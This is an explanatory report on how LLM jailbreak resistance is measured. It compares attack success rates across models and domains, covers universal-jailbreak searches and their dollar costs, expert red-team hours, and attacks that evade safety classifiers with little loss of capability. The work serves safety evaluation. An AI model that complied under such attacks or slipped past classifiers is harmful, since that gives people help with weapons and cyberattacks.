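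The ranking also changes with the subject. On cybersecurity requests, the attacks succeeded 9.24% of the time against Opus 4.8, 0.28% against Fable 5 and 1.17% against Fable 5.1. On requests about psychological manipulation, the rate against Fable 5.1 was 45.6%. Fable 5.1 did improve on child safety, where the tree search's success rate fell from 10.2% to 5.5%.

These differences help explain why a July finding was more favourable than Franco's. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's test, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. FAR.AI looked only at chemical, biological and cyber attacks, and asked how much it would cost to jailbreak each model reliably. Franco covered a much wider range of harms and counted every confirmed harmful reply. A model can therefore produce hundreds of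 harmful replies in Franco's test even if FAR.AI finds no reliable way to jailbreak it.

### Single messages and conversations give different rankings

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026) is the largest recent comparison of single-turn and multi-turn attacks. It tested 15 closed models for Cisco, a networking and security company. Each model received 2,006 single-turn prompts, or 30,090 in all, and the multi-turn test made 6,986 attacks over the course of 1,456 conversations. The attack success rate ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single-turn attacks and from 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks.

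| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
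| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

Single-turn scores are a poor guide to how well a model resists multi-turn attacks, as Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite show most clearly. Single-turn attacks succeeded about 34% of the time against each, but the two models had the highest and lowest multi-turn attack success rates of all 15 tested. Single-turn scores were still somewhat informative, since all five Claude models scored below 4% and had fairly low multi-turn rates of 11% to 16%. But GPT-5.4 also scored below 4%, and about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks on it succeeded.

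Attacks on Amazon's three Nova models succeeded less often in the multi-turn test than in the single-turn test. An attacker who can send several messages can always start with the best single message, so a good multi-turn attack on the same requests should succeed at least as often as a single-turn one. The rates probably fell because the two tests used different material. The single-turn prompts followed fixed templates, and the Cisco team had chosen some of them for their high success rates. The multi-turn attacks used their own strategies and covered their own list of harms. The results therefore suggest that the multi-turn attackers didn't try what worked in the single-turn test, so the lower rates aren't evidence that a longer conversation makes Nova safer.

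Some of the increases, including GPT-5.4's ninefold rise, may also come from different requests rather than the extra turns. The study is therefore stronger evidence that single-turn and multi-turn scores aren't interchangeable than of how much harm the extra turns add. The first point matters more to a buyer or developer who has only a single-turn score. The gap between the two scores exceeded 15 points for eight of the 15 models, and Conley and Chang recommend a manual review before deployment when the gap is that large.

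Small differences in the multi-turn column mean little. Each model faced about 466 attacks, which would give GPT-5.4's rate a margin of error of about 4 percentage points if the attacks were independent. But they came from only about 97 conversations per model, and if attacks within a conversation tend to succeed or fail together, the margin could be as wide as 9 points. The results can distinguish Gemini 3 Pro from GPT-5.4, but not GPT-5.4 from GPT-5.2.

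Conley and Chang took the success labels from Cisco's existing testing process and did not recheck them. They also tested the models without the filters and instructions that a finished product would add, so attacks might succeed less often against such a product. Cisco sells AI security products and benefits if buyers conclude that a model needs extra protection. None of this explains the large differences between models, since Cisco tested every model with the same software and prompts.

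### Developer matters more than size

The highest failure rates come from the December 2025 TEMPEST replication, in which Young attacked ten models from that year, most of them open-weight. The attack succeeded on 839 of the 1,000 combinations of model and request.

| Model | Total parameters | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 billion | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 100% |
| GLM-4.6 | 357 billion | 99% |
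| DeepSeek V3.1 | 671 billion | 99% |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 97% |
| Cogito 2.1 | 671 billion | 96% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 21 billion | 78% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 117 billion | 73% |
| MiniMax M2 | 230 billion | 55% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 trillion | 42% |

The attack's success rate was between 96% and 100% against six of the ten models, and between 42% and 78% against the other four. Mistral Large 3 was so easy to jailbreak that the attack needed only 115 queries for all 100 requests.

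The order of the four more resistant models is less certain because the program did not send them all the same number of queries. It sent GPT-OSS 20B about 80 queries per request but Kimi K2 Thinking only 28. The program drops conversations that score poorly, so a model that refuses firmly at the start may face fewer attempts. Kimi K2 Thinking might have failed more often if it had received as many queries as GPT-OSS 20B.

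The smallest model in the table and one of the largest, measured by the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), both failed on every request. Young reports a rank correlation of −0.12 between size and ASR, where 0 means no relationship and −1 would mean that larger models always resisted better. Recalculating it from the published rates gives about −0.08, or about +0.2 without Kimi K2 Thinking, which is Kimi K2 with extended reasoning. Ten models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but these results don't support the idea that developers can rely on size to make a model safer.

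Cisco also found lower multi-turn attack success rates for smaller models. OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of its closed models, but it sells GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano as smaller versions of GPT-5.4. Their rates were 12.18% and 12.61%, about half that of the full model. One possible reason is that a weaker model sometimes complies but gives an answer too poor to count as a successful attack, though the study did not test this.

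The developer explains more of the variation in failure rates, though not all of it. In Cisco's multi-turn test, the rates for Anthropic's five models were within about five percentage points of each other, while the rate for Google's only entry was more than four times as high as any of them. Among the models that Young attacked, both of OpenAI's did better than those from Mistral, DeepSeek and Zhipu. But the rates for Amazon's models ranged from 7.89% to 30.85%, and switching on reasoning halved the rate for Grok 4.1 Fast. Anyone who wants to know how a particular model behaves therefore needs to test it in the configuration they plan to use.

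The success of an attack depended much more on the model than on the conversational strategy. Conley and Chang sorted their attacks into five families of strategy, whose average success rates ranged from 20.0% to 29.9%. Within each family, the most and least resistant models were at least 79 percentage points apart.

Many of these models are no longer their developers' latest. OpenAI has moved from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, Google from Gemini 3 Pro to the Gemini 4 family, and xAI from Grok 4.1 Fast to Grok 4.5 and later versions. Anthropic has replaced the Claude models in Cisco's study and released newer models than the three Franco tested. DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2 also have successors. The old results still matter for open-weight models, because people can keep running copies they have downloaded.

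### How 1% and 88% can both be correct

Cisco's multi-turn attacks had an 88% success rate against Grok 4.1 Fast, while attacks in Gray Swan's chemical weapons test had a success rate of about 1% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Some of that gap probably reflects differences between the models, since Cisco found an 80-point difference between models on the same test. But changing the test can also change the rate a lot for the same model.

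The number of attempts is the simplest example. If each attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, then the chance of at least one success in 150 attempts would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.014)^{150} \approx 0.88$$

If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 150 times against a model with a 1.4% success rate per attempt would succeed at least once 88% of the time. Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who learns from refusals may need fewer attempts, while a request that the model always refuses may never succeed.

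The measured success rate of attacks also depends on how many turns are counted. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built 21 scenarios in which an attacker model adapts to a target's replies over several rounds. When they counted only the attacker's first turn, before it had seen any replies, the success rate was between 0% and 1%.

The rule for judging success can have an effect of similar size. Franco's five judges reviewed one set of replies from Opus 4.8. The success rate was 10.39% if one harmful verdict was enough and 1.37% if all five judges had to agree. The rule also changed which model looked weakest. Opus 4.8 had a higher rate than Fable 5.1 when one or two votes were enough, and a lower rate when the rule required three or more.

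Success rates also depend on what the attacker requests. Across all the models in Cisco's study, multi-turn attacks succeeded 61.3% of the time on requests about murder and 3.7% on requests about bomb threats. Each figure is based on 75 attacks or fewer, so neither is precise, but a test made up mostly of murder requests would clearly produce a much higher overall rate than one made up mostly of bomb-threat requests. Gray Swan's low rates are for chemical and biological weapons, where developers have strong reasons to concentrate their safeguards. Those rates don't show how the same models would respond to requests about fraud or harassment.

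Safeguards outside the model can greatly change the result. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes tests of the same underlying model in several configurations. SecureBio asked for help evading screening, the checks meant to stop people from obtaining dangerous biological material. An early version with OpenAI's outside classifiers switched off rarely refused, while versions with the full production safeguards refused every time. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the task. These were not multi-turn attacks, but anyone running a multi-turn test would also have to choose which version to attack.

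A model's behavior may change from one month to the next even if its name stays the same. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated tests of models from ten developers on 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless. Between early October and early November 2026, the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. Results for most of the other models barely changed in that period.

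## Which measure of resistance can a release decision rest on?

A model that gives in to 1% of attacks may be hard to misuse or fairly easy. It depends on how many times an attacker can try, and on whether any dangerous request can succeed or only a few. Testers use five main measures of resistance, each suited to a different question:

| Measure | Question |
|---|---|
| Success per attempt | How often does one attack work? |
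| Success within *n* attempts | How often does a persistent attacker get help with a given request? |
| Existence of a universal jailbreak | Does any single reusable attack work on most requests in a domain? |
| Cost to find a universal jailbreak | How much would an attacker have to spend? |
| Expert hours to find one | How long would a skilled attacker need? |

### From one attempt to many

Success per attempt is the easiest measure to collect, and developers cite it publicly. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before GPT-6 Astra's release, reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are good evidence that the newer model resists those attacks better, but weaker evidence of how well it resists a determined attacker, who can try again after a refusal.

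The chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts, each with the same chance *p*, is

$$P_n = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

The average success rate per attempt can be a badly misleading measure of a model's resistance to repeated attacks. Suppose two models face the same 1,000 harmful requests. Against the first, every attempt on every request has a 1% chance of success. After 100 attempts at each request, 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of the requests have succeeded at least once. Against the second, ten of the requests succeed every time and the other 990 never do, so the figure after 100 attempts is still 1%. Both models have an average success rate of 1% per attempt, so a tester who reports only that average can't tell them apart.

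The two models also need different fixes. The first model isn't weak on particular requests, so its developer has to lower the attacker's chance of success on every request or limit the number of attempts. The second model's developer can find a weak request with a single attempt and then train or filter against it, but the failure is still serious if the ten requests are the most dangerous ones.

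Most models probably fall between these extremes. If half the requests had a 2% chance per attempt and the other half had none, the average would again be 1%, and about 43% of all requests would succeed within 100 attempts. If each request's chance stays the same across attempts, putting the average rate into the formula overstates the danger whenever some requests are harder than others.

An adaptive attacker can cause the opposite error, because its chance of success may rise as it learns. Suppose the first attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and the attacker learns enough from each refusal to add 0.1 percentage points to the next attempt's chance. Using the first attempt's rate, the formula gives a 9.5% chance of at least one success within 100 attempts, but the true chance is above 99%.

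It is therefore safer to measure success within *n* attempts directly, by attacking each request repeatedly and averaging the results across requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of this kind by Gray Swan, which estimated the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts at 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks were prompt injections, which hide instructions in material the model reads, but the same measure works for jailbreaks.

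By coincidence, 8.5% is also the share of requests that Astra did not refuse in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests. If the formula held, an 8.5% chance of success within 15 attempts would mean a chance of only about 0.6% per attempt. The two figures therefore describe very different levels of resistance, even before allowing for the different kinds of attack.

The same system card describes a multi-turn test that comes closer to what a release decision needs. OpenAI used adaptive attackers that it had kept out of the model's training, and counted the model as successful only if it gave no harmful help in any of *n* attacks. It plotted the result against *n*, which shows how quickly resistance falls as the number of attacks grows. OpenAI ran this test without its production filters.

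Even a carefully measured rate applies only to the conditions of the test. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) kept the attacks fixed while changing the model's operating state, and found that testing only the ordinary state may miss weaknesses that appear in other states.

### When every attack fails

A test with no successes does not show that the chance of success is zero. It does set an upper limit, which statisticians estimate with the rule of three. The limit is the highest value of *p* at which a run of *n* failures would still happen 5% of the time:

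$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 100 independent attempts all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that the chance of success is below about 3%. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the tester needs 3,000 failures in a row.

The rule of three requires independent attempts, and repeated attacks on the same request aren't independent. Take the model with ten weak requests out of 1,000, and suppose a tester picks 50 requests at random and attacks each one 1,000 times. There is about a 60% chance that the sample contains none of the weak requests and all 50,000 attempts fail. Applying the rule of three to those attempts would then seem to put the success rate below 0.006%, when the true average is 1%. The attempts provide plenty of evidence about the 50 sampled requests but very little about the other 950. For the share of requests that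 are vulnerable, the right value of *n* is 50, which gives an upper limit of 6%.

To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of requests succeed within 100 attempts, a tester must make 100 attempts at each of about 300 independently chosen requests and see no successes. At ten turns per attempt, that takes about 300,000 queries. Young's TEMPEST replication cost about 2.5 cents per query, so the test would cost about $7,400 at that rate. A frontier model would probably cost more to test, but cost is unlikely to be a large developer's main obstacle.

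It may be harder to write 300 distinct dangerous requests in a single domain. FAR.AI's leaderboard used 72 per domain, so even if no attack succeeded, the upper limit on the success rate would be about 4%, or higher after accounting for successes the judge missed. This limit applies only to the attackers tested.

### Why universal jailbreaks need their own measure

Someone trying to build a weapon would need answers to many questions, and a universal jailbreak could supply most of them after a single search. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) compares such a jailbreak to a recipe. Davies heads the red team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models.

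An average success rate can hide an attack that always works. If 9,999 out of 10,000 attacks never work and one works on every request, the average success rate is only 0.01%, but anyone who learns that one attack can get everything the safeguards were meant to protect.

Knowing only that a model has a universal jailbreak does not help much with a release decision, because testers have usually found one. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that the institute had found one in every system it had tested. A developer that refused to release any model with a universal jailbreak might never have released a model.

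Whether testers find a universal jailbreak depends heavily on how they search. Timm and colleagues found none for GPT-5.5 in FAR.AI's tests, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts found one for the same model. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-turn tasks where the model acted as an agent. FAR.AI ran its tests later, so OpenAI may have fixed the weakness by then, but FAR.AI's simpler attacks might have missed it anyway.

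### What FAR.AI's dollar figures measure

If most models have a universal jailbreak, a developer needs to know how hard it is to find. FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard expresses the difficulty in dollars. Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, which can form more than 100 million valid combinations. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together 500 more. Each combination was a candidate jailbreak, and went through up to three rounds for each model and domain:

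1. The candidate had to succeed on at least half of eight requests.
2. It then had to succeed on at least half of 24 new requests.
3. Finally, it had to succeed on at least 75% of the domain's full set of 72 requests.

FAR.AI counted a candidate as a universal jailbreak if it passed all three rounds. The early rounds saved money by eliminating weak candidates before the full test.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert-chosen candidates | Average cost by random search |
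|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found; estimated above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found; estimated above $14,200 |

FAR.AI calculated the first two costs by dividing its spending on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The figures imply total spending of roughly $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

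A jailbreak counted towards the $58 figure for Grok if it was universal in just one of the five domains tested. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* presents $58 as the price of an attack that drew harmful information from Grok in every domain, which the technical report does not support. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in biology for either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The biology result is uncertain, however, because FAR.AI's judge missed about a third of the real successes in that domain and could have given a score below 75% even to a jailbreak that always worked.

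The cost also depends on the attacker's skill. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's candidates were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of those chosen at random. An attacker with the same expertise would usually need to try one or two candidates, while someone choosing at random would need to try about 16. The dollar figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they exclude the labour of building it.

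### Why the second estimate gives different prices

FAR.AI's headline figure is an average over every universal jailbreak it found, but a real attacker may need only one. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, which is roughly

$$\text{cost} \approx \text{price per attempt} \times \text{candidates tried} \times \text{attempts per candidate}$$

It models an attacker who tries candidate jailbreaks in random order. The attacker tests each one on eight requests, drops it if it succeeds on fewer than half, and otherwise continues to 103 requests to confirm that it is reliable. The search ends at the first confirmed universal jailbreak. By a standard sample-size calculation, 103 requests are enough to give an 80% chance of recognising a candidate that succeeds 85% of the time, while keeping the risk of accepting one that succeeds only 75% of the time to about 5%.

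The second estimate also gives less credit to candidates that barely pass and adjusts for near-duplicate candidates, both of which raise the cost. For Grok 4.5, the cost ranges from $102 for chemical weapons to $206 for cyber attacks, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro from $307 to $581, leaving out biology. If the attacker skips the eight-request screen and runs the full test on every candidate, the ranges rise to $719–$954 for Grok and about $1,900–$6,200 for Gemini.

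A universal cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs $24, $206 or $954, depending on the calculation. The $24 figure is the simple average for the cyber domain alone. The models ranked in the same order under all the settings FAR.AI tried, so the ranking is more reliable than any of the prices.

The adjustment for near-duplicates is debatable. An attacker who picks candidates at random will find a working one just as quickly whether or not the working ones are similar. Similarity matters more to the developer, who may be able to block ten similar jailbreaks with one fix.

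The $14,200 lower bound needs even more care. FAR.AI calculated it with the rule of three, since none of the candidates had worked. But the published bound is the same for all twelve combinations of model and domain where FAR.AI found nothing, whether or not the attacker screens candidates first. Screening should make a large difference, because it cuts the attempts wasted on a hopeless candidate from 103 to eight. The figure is best read as a rough limit on what this search could rule out, not as a price for breaking Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in particular.

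A search that finds no universal jailbreaks doesn't prove that none exist. With no successes among 1,000 random candidates, up to about 0.3% of candidates could still be universal jailbreaks. If the sample was representative of all 100 million combinations, there could be as many as 300,000.

The biggest limitation is that all of FAR.AI's attacks were static, including those with follow-up messages. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because running them across so many candidates and requests would have cost too much. They note that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where static attacks tend to stop making progress. The prices therefore don't measure resistance to adaptive multi-turn attacks, and they are least informative about the two models that did best. FAR.AI treats its test as a minimum standard.

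### Measuring an expert's time

AISI measures how long its own red-teamers take to find a universal jailbreak. Unlike FAR.AI's prices, this measure accounts for skill and adaptation. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. Jailbreaking the first took 10 minutes because a publicly known attack worked. The second took more than seven hours, about forty times as long, and required a new attack. AISI expected a novice to need far longer, but seven hours is less than a working day for someone with the right skills.

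The time needed to jailbreak a model can vary as much between kinds of harm as between models. Davies describes one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. He also reports a range from about 30 minutes to five hours across different companies' latest models. A developer that gives a single time for a whole model could be describing only its best-defended domain.

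Davies calls expert time a "pretty rough metric", and one reason it is rough is that the time needed to find a jailbreak depends partly on luck. Suppose each figure comes from a single search, and that experts find jailbreaks at random but at a steady average rate. For two equally resistant models, the chance that the second takes at least *r* times as long as the first is 1/(1 + *r*). A fortyfold gap, such as the increase from 10 minutes to seven hours, would arise by luck about 2% of the time, so that improvement is probably real. A tenfold gap, such as 30 minutes compared with five hours, would arise by luck about 9% of the time, so a single comparison of that size is less convincing. This calculation is only a guide, because experts learn as they work and the rate may not stay steady.

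An hour of expert time can also include different amounts of automated work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI's team using a custom algorithm to send thousands of automated questions and prompts to a model that had refused. It also reports that the team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. This doesn't show that safeguards had weakened since the seven-hour result, because the domains were different and Davies says his team develops more sophisticated attacks each time the defences improve. Hours are most useful for comparing two models when the same team attacks both with the same tools.

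### Counting the attacker's computation

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing attacks by the number of arithmetic operations that the attacker, target and judge models perform, which avoids relying on prices or a particular expert. The idea comes from computer security, where engineers describe a system's strength by the effort needed to break it. If one model complies on the first attempt and another on the tenth, the attack success rate within ten attempts is 100% for both, even though the second model took ten times the effort to break.

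The method plots the share of successful attacks against the average computation spent and summarises the curve with two numbers. The first is the computation needed to reach a 50% success rate. The second is the average success gained per unit of computation, which is useful when an attack never reaches 50%, since the first number is then infinite.

Which model looks safer can depend on how many queries the attacker is allowed. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a small Qwen3 model with a version that had extra safety training, using an attacker model that rewrote its message after each refusal. Within ten queries, the attack succeeded 98% of the time against the original and 75% against the safety-trained version. With only a few queries, however, the original was more resistant. A developer who tested only a few attempts could therefore have chosen the wrong model for an environment with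 persistent attackers.

Some attacks also stop improving however many attempts the attacker makes. When the researchers developed an attack on a small open model and then used it on a larger one, its success rate rose at first but levelled off at 15%. Extrapolating from the first few attempts with 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ would not have predicted that limit.

Computation is a less natural measure for closed models, because an attacker pays the developer's price per query regardless of how much computation the developer uses to answer it. Computation also depends on the target's size. One attack in the study, which required access to the target's internal workings, needed 20 times as much computation to reach a 50% success rate on a 7-billion-parameter model as on a 0.5-billion-parameter one. But the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, and the computation per step of that attack grows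 roughly in proportion to model size, so most of the increase comes from running a larger model rather than from greater resistance.

The study's method is more useful for release decisions than its results. Its models had at most 8 billion parameters, its attackers had at most ten queries, and none of its attacks targeted a specific defence. Nobody has yet published the same curves for adaptive multi-turn attacks on closed frontier models.

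### Choosing a measure for the decision

While a model is still in training, the success rate per attempt on a fixed set of attacks is usually the most practical measure. Developers can easily repeat it for every version, and a sudden rise can indicate a problem. A low rate justifies moving on to harder tests, but it is not enough on its own to justify releasing a model with dangerous capabilities.

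For general release, the main measure should be how often an attacker succeeds within *n* attempts, tested with adaptive multi-turn attackers that played no part in training. The developer should report it separately for each dangerous domain, because an average over all harms could hide a weakness in biology or cyber. *n* should reflect how many attempts a real attacker could make before account controls intervene. If attackers can easily open new accounts, *n* should be much larger than the limit for one account. The developer should test the product with its filters on, since that is what the public will use, and also test the model without them to see how much its resistance depends on them.

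This measure needs to be supplemented with a search for universal jailbreaks, because a single reusable attack can defeat safeguards that withstand nearly every other attack. A universal jailbreak that gives access to a dangerous capability is a strong reason to delay or restrict a release until the developer has fixed the weakness. If the search finds nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on how thorough the search was, so the developer should report who searched, for how long, with what tools, and whether the attacks adapted to the model's replies.

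The best way to measure that effort depends on the likely attacker. Dollar costs suit an attacker with little expertise who uses existing tools, and also help a buyer or government compare several models under the same test. Expert hours are more informative about well-resourced groups, which can afford specialists and would hardly be hindered by a cost of a few hundred dollars, or even $14,200. Computation suits open-weight models, whose users supply their own hardware, but AISI found that people with access to the weights can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals. For those models, the effort needed to remove the safeguards matters more than the effort needed to get round them in conversation.

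After release, the decision is usually about a specific jailbreak that someone has reported. In 2026, Anthropic proposed a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that scores the capability a technique provides, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. A technique that is already public gets the highest score for ease of discovery, while one that took months of specialist work and that a trusted researcher has kept confidential can score zero. Two jailbreaks with the same success rate may therefore call for different responses, such as an immediate restriction on access for one and a routine repair for the other.

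## When is a successful attack dangerous?

Success rates, dollar costs and expert hours measure how easily someone can get past a model's safeguards, but not how much harm could follow, because a reply that a judge marks as harmful may have no practical use.

### From a harmful reply to actual harm

A reply about weapons or hacking has to be accurate before it can contribute to a real-world attack. A model can invent a detailed procedure that would never work, and a judge that scores replies on their detail may count it as a successful attack on the model.

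The reply also has to add to what the person could already do. Testers can measure this added ability, often called uplift, by having novices attempt simulated steps of a harmful task with and without the model. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, describes this kind of test. If the novices do just as well with a search engine, the model has added nothing. Uplift also depends on the person. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) points out that a cyberattack takes tools, skills and resources, which differ from one attacker to another. A reply that is decisive for one person may therefore be useless to someone who already knew it or can't act on it.

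A serious project usually needs many answers, which is why Davies and his team at AISI look for universal jailbreaks rather than single toxic replies. Small error rates compound over many answers. Suppose a project needs 20 correct answers in a row, and the person can't spot mistakes. If each answer has a 90% chance of being right, the project succeeds about 12% of the time. At 97%, it succeeds about 54% of the time.

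The attacker also has to avoid detection long enough to finish. Each request gives a filter, a monitor or a human reviewer another chance to catch the misuse, so a technique that works once may still fail over a week of use.

### What an overall success rate hides

An overall ASR counts every successful attack equally, regardless of how much harm it could do. For example, a test might contain 900 requests for profanity and 100 for help with weapons. If one model complies with 90 of the profanity requests and none of the weapons requests, its ASR is 9%. If another complies with none of the profanity requests but 40 of the weapons requests, its ASR is 4%. The second model looks more than twice as safe, although it is the only one that helped with weapons.

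Real tests also mix harms of very different severity. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, for example, combines ten categories of harm in its overall rates. Gray Swan avoids much of this problem by publishing separate results for chemical and biological weapons. Even within one domain, though, a successful attack on a textbook question counts as much as one on the step an attacker could not have managed alone.

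### Do jailbreaks make the answers worse?

A jailbreak may make the model's answers worse, which is one reason to worry less about successful attacks. Researchers call this loss of quality the jailbreak tax. Many attacks disguise a request or surround it with long instructions, and the model has to work through these as well as answer the question.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier evidence for the jailbreak tax, the loss of capability a model suffers when jailbroken, and tests whether it persists in frontier models. Souly and colleagues found in 2024 that many published attacks produced replies that complied in form but were of poor quality. In 2025 Nikolić and colleagues measured the loss for eight attacks and found that it ranged from almost nothing to more than 90%.

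The new study, which Anthropic researchers published in May 2026, covered 28 jailbreaks and five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 through two versions of Sonnet (4 and 4.5) to two of Opus (4.5 and 4.6). Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards. The researchers applied each one to harmless multiple-choice questions with known answers, so they could measure accuracy without producing anything dangerous. The questions came from five tests, which differ in how much a model gains by reasoning before it answers:

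| Test | Subject | Gain from reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology questions | Knowledge related to biological weapons | 1 point |
| ProtocolQA | Laboratory procedures | 7 points |
| VCT, text-only questions | Virology | 7 points |
| CloningScenarios | DNA cloning | 17 points |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 25 points |

For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of putting the question and kept the best score, since a determined attacker would also look for the wording that works best. They then calculated

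$$\text{relative loss} = \frac{a_0 - a_J}{a_0}$$

where $a_0$ is the model's accuracy without a jailbreak and $a_J$ its accuracy with one.

Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, or 20.4 percentage points, which implies that its average score fell from about 62% to 41%. Opus 4.6, with its thinking effort set to the maximum, lost 7.7%, or 7.1 points, which implies a fall from about 92% to 85%. The real difference between the models is probably wider, because guessing earns some marks on a multiple-choice test. If every question had four options, Haiku would have lost more than half of its score above chance, and Opus about a tenth.

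Weaker models often failed because they couldn't work out what a disguised question was asking. In the transcripts that Zhu and colleagues examined, decoding the question successfully had a correlation of 0.79 with answering it correctly, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Opus 4.5 could decode several disguises that Haiku 4.5 could not.

The loss was larger on questions that needed more reasoning. Across all the models, it averaged 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on the WMDP biology questions. Because there were only five tests, the researchers treat this pattern as suggestive.

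The loss may also be larger on long tasks. In a preliminary experiment, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals carried out an agentic task, in which a model takes a series of actions. A subset of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average. Errors that build up from step to step could produce a loss of that size. If a jailbroken model keeps 92.3% of its usual accuracy at each step, and every step has to succeed, then after six steps it keeps

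$$0.923^6 \approx 0.62$$

of its usual chance of success, a loss of 38%. The researchers suggest that errors may compound in this way but did not test it.

### What this does to a safety argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer could use one to argue that a successful jailbreak would do limited harm because the jailbroken model would no longer be good enough to help with a weapon. Zhu and colleagues recommend that safety cases for frontier models not rely on this argument.

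Jailbroken Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost some performance but still outscored Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on all five tests. Anthropic had considered Sonnet 4.5 worth protecting, and already uses classifiers to block dangerous biology requests to it.

The average loss is also the wrong figure for a safety case, because an attacker can choose the jailbreak that least damages the model's abilities. Most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past Anthropic's current classifiers. An automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking got between 92% and 100% of 25 harmful biology requests past them, depending on the model, and it reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%. The versions of this attack that evaded the classifier best did no more damage than the others, so defenders can't assume that the model will lose more of its abilities when an attacker has to evade a stronger filter.

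An attacker who evades the classifier 92% of the time could still be blocked during a long project. If the project took 20 requests and the classifier had an independent 8% chance of blocking each one, it would block at least one of them about 81% of the time. This helps only if the developer acts on the block, and at 100% evasion the classifier would not block any requests.

The Anthropic study is weaker evidence about multi-turn attacks because its 28 jailbreaks used fixed templates, and no attacker model adapted them during a conversation. In the earlier study by Nikolić and colleagues, the losses above 90% came from attacks in which another model rewrote the request, which are the closest to the automated attacks in most multi-turn tests. The rewriting may have changed what the question asked, and the target models were much older, so a loss that large may not appear in a frontier model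 today. The loss might also be larger on harmful questions than on the harmless ones in the Anthropic study, because a model that only half complies may leave out the important part. A developer who wants to argue that this loss makes a successful attack less dangerous therefore has to measure it for the particular model, attack and task.

### Rating a jailbreak by severity

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a common rating for jailbreaks, based on the capability a jailbreak provides, its scope and how easy it is to use. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares the rating to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first.

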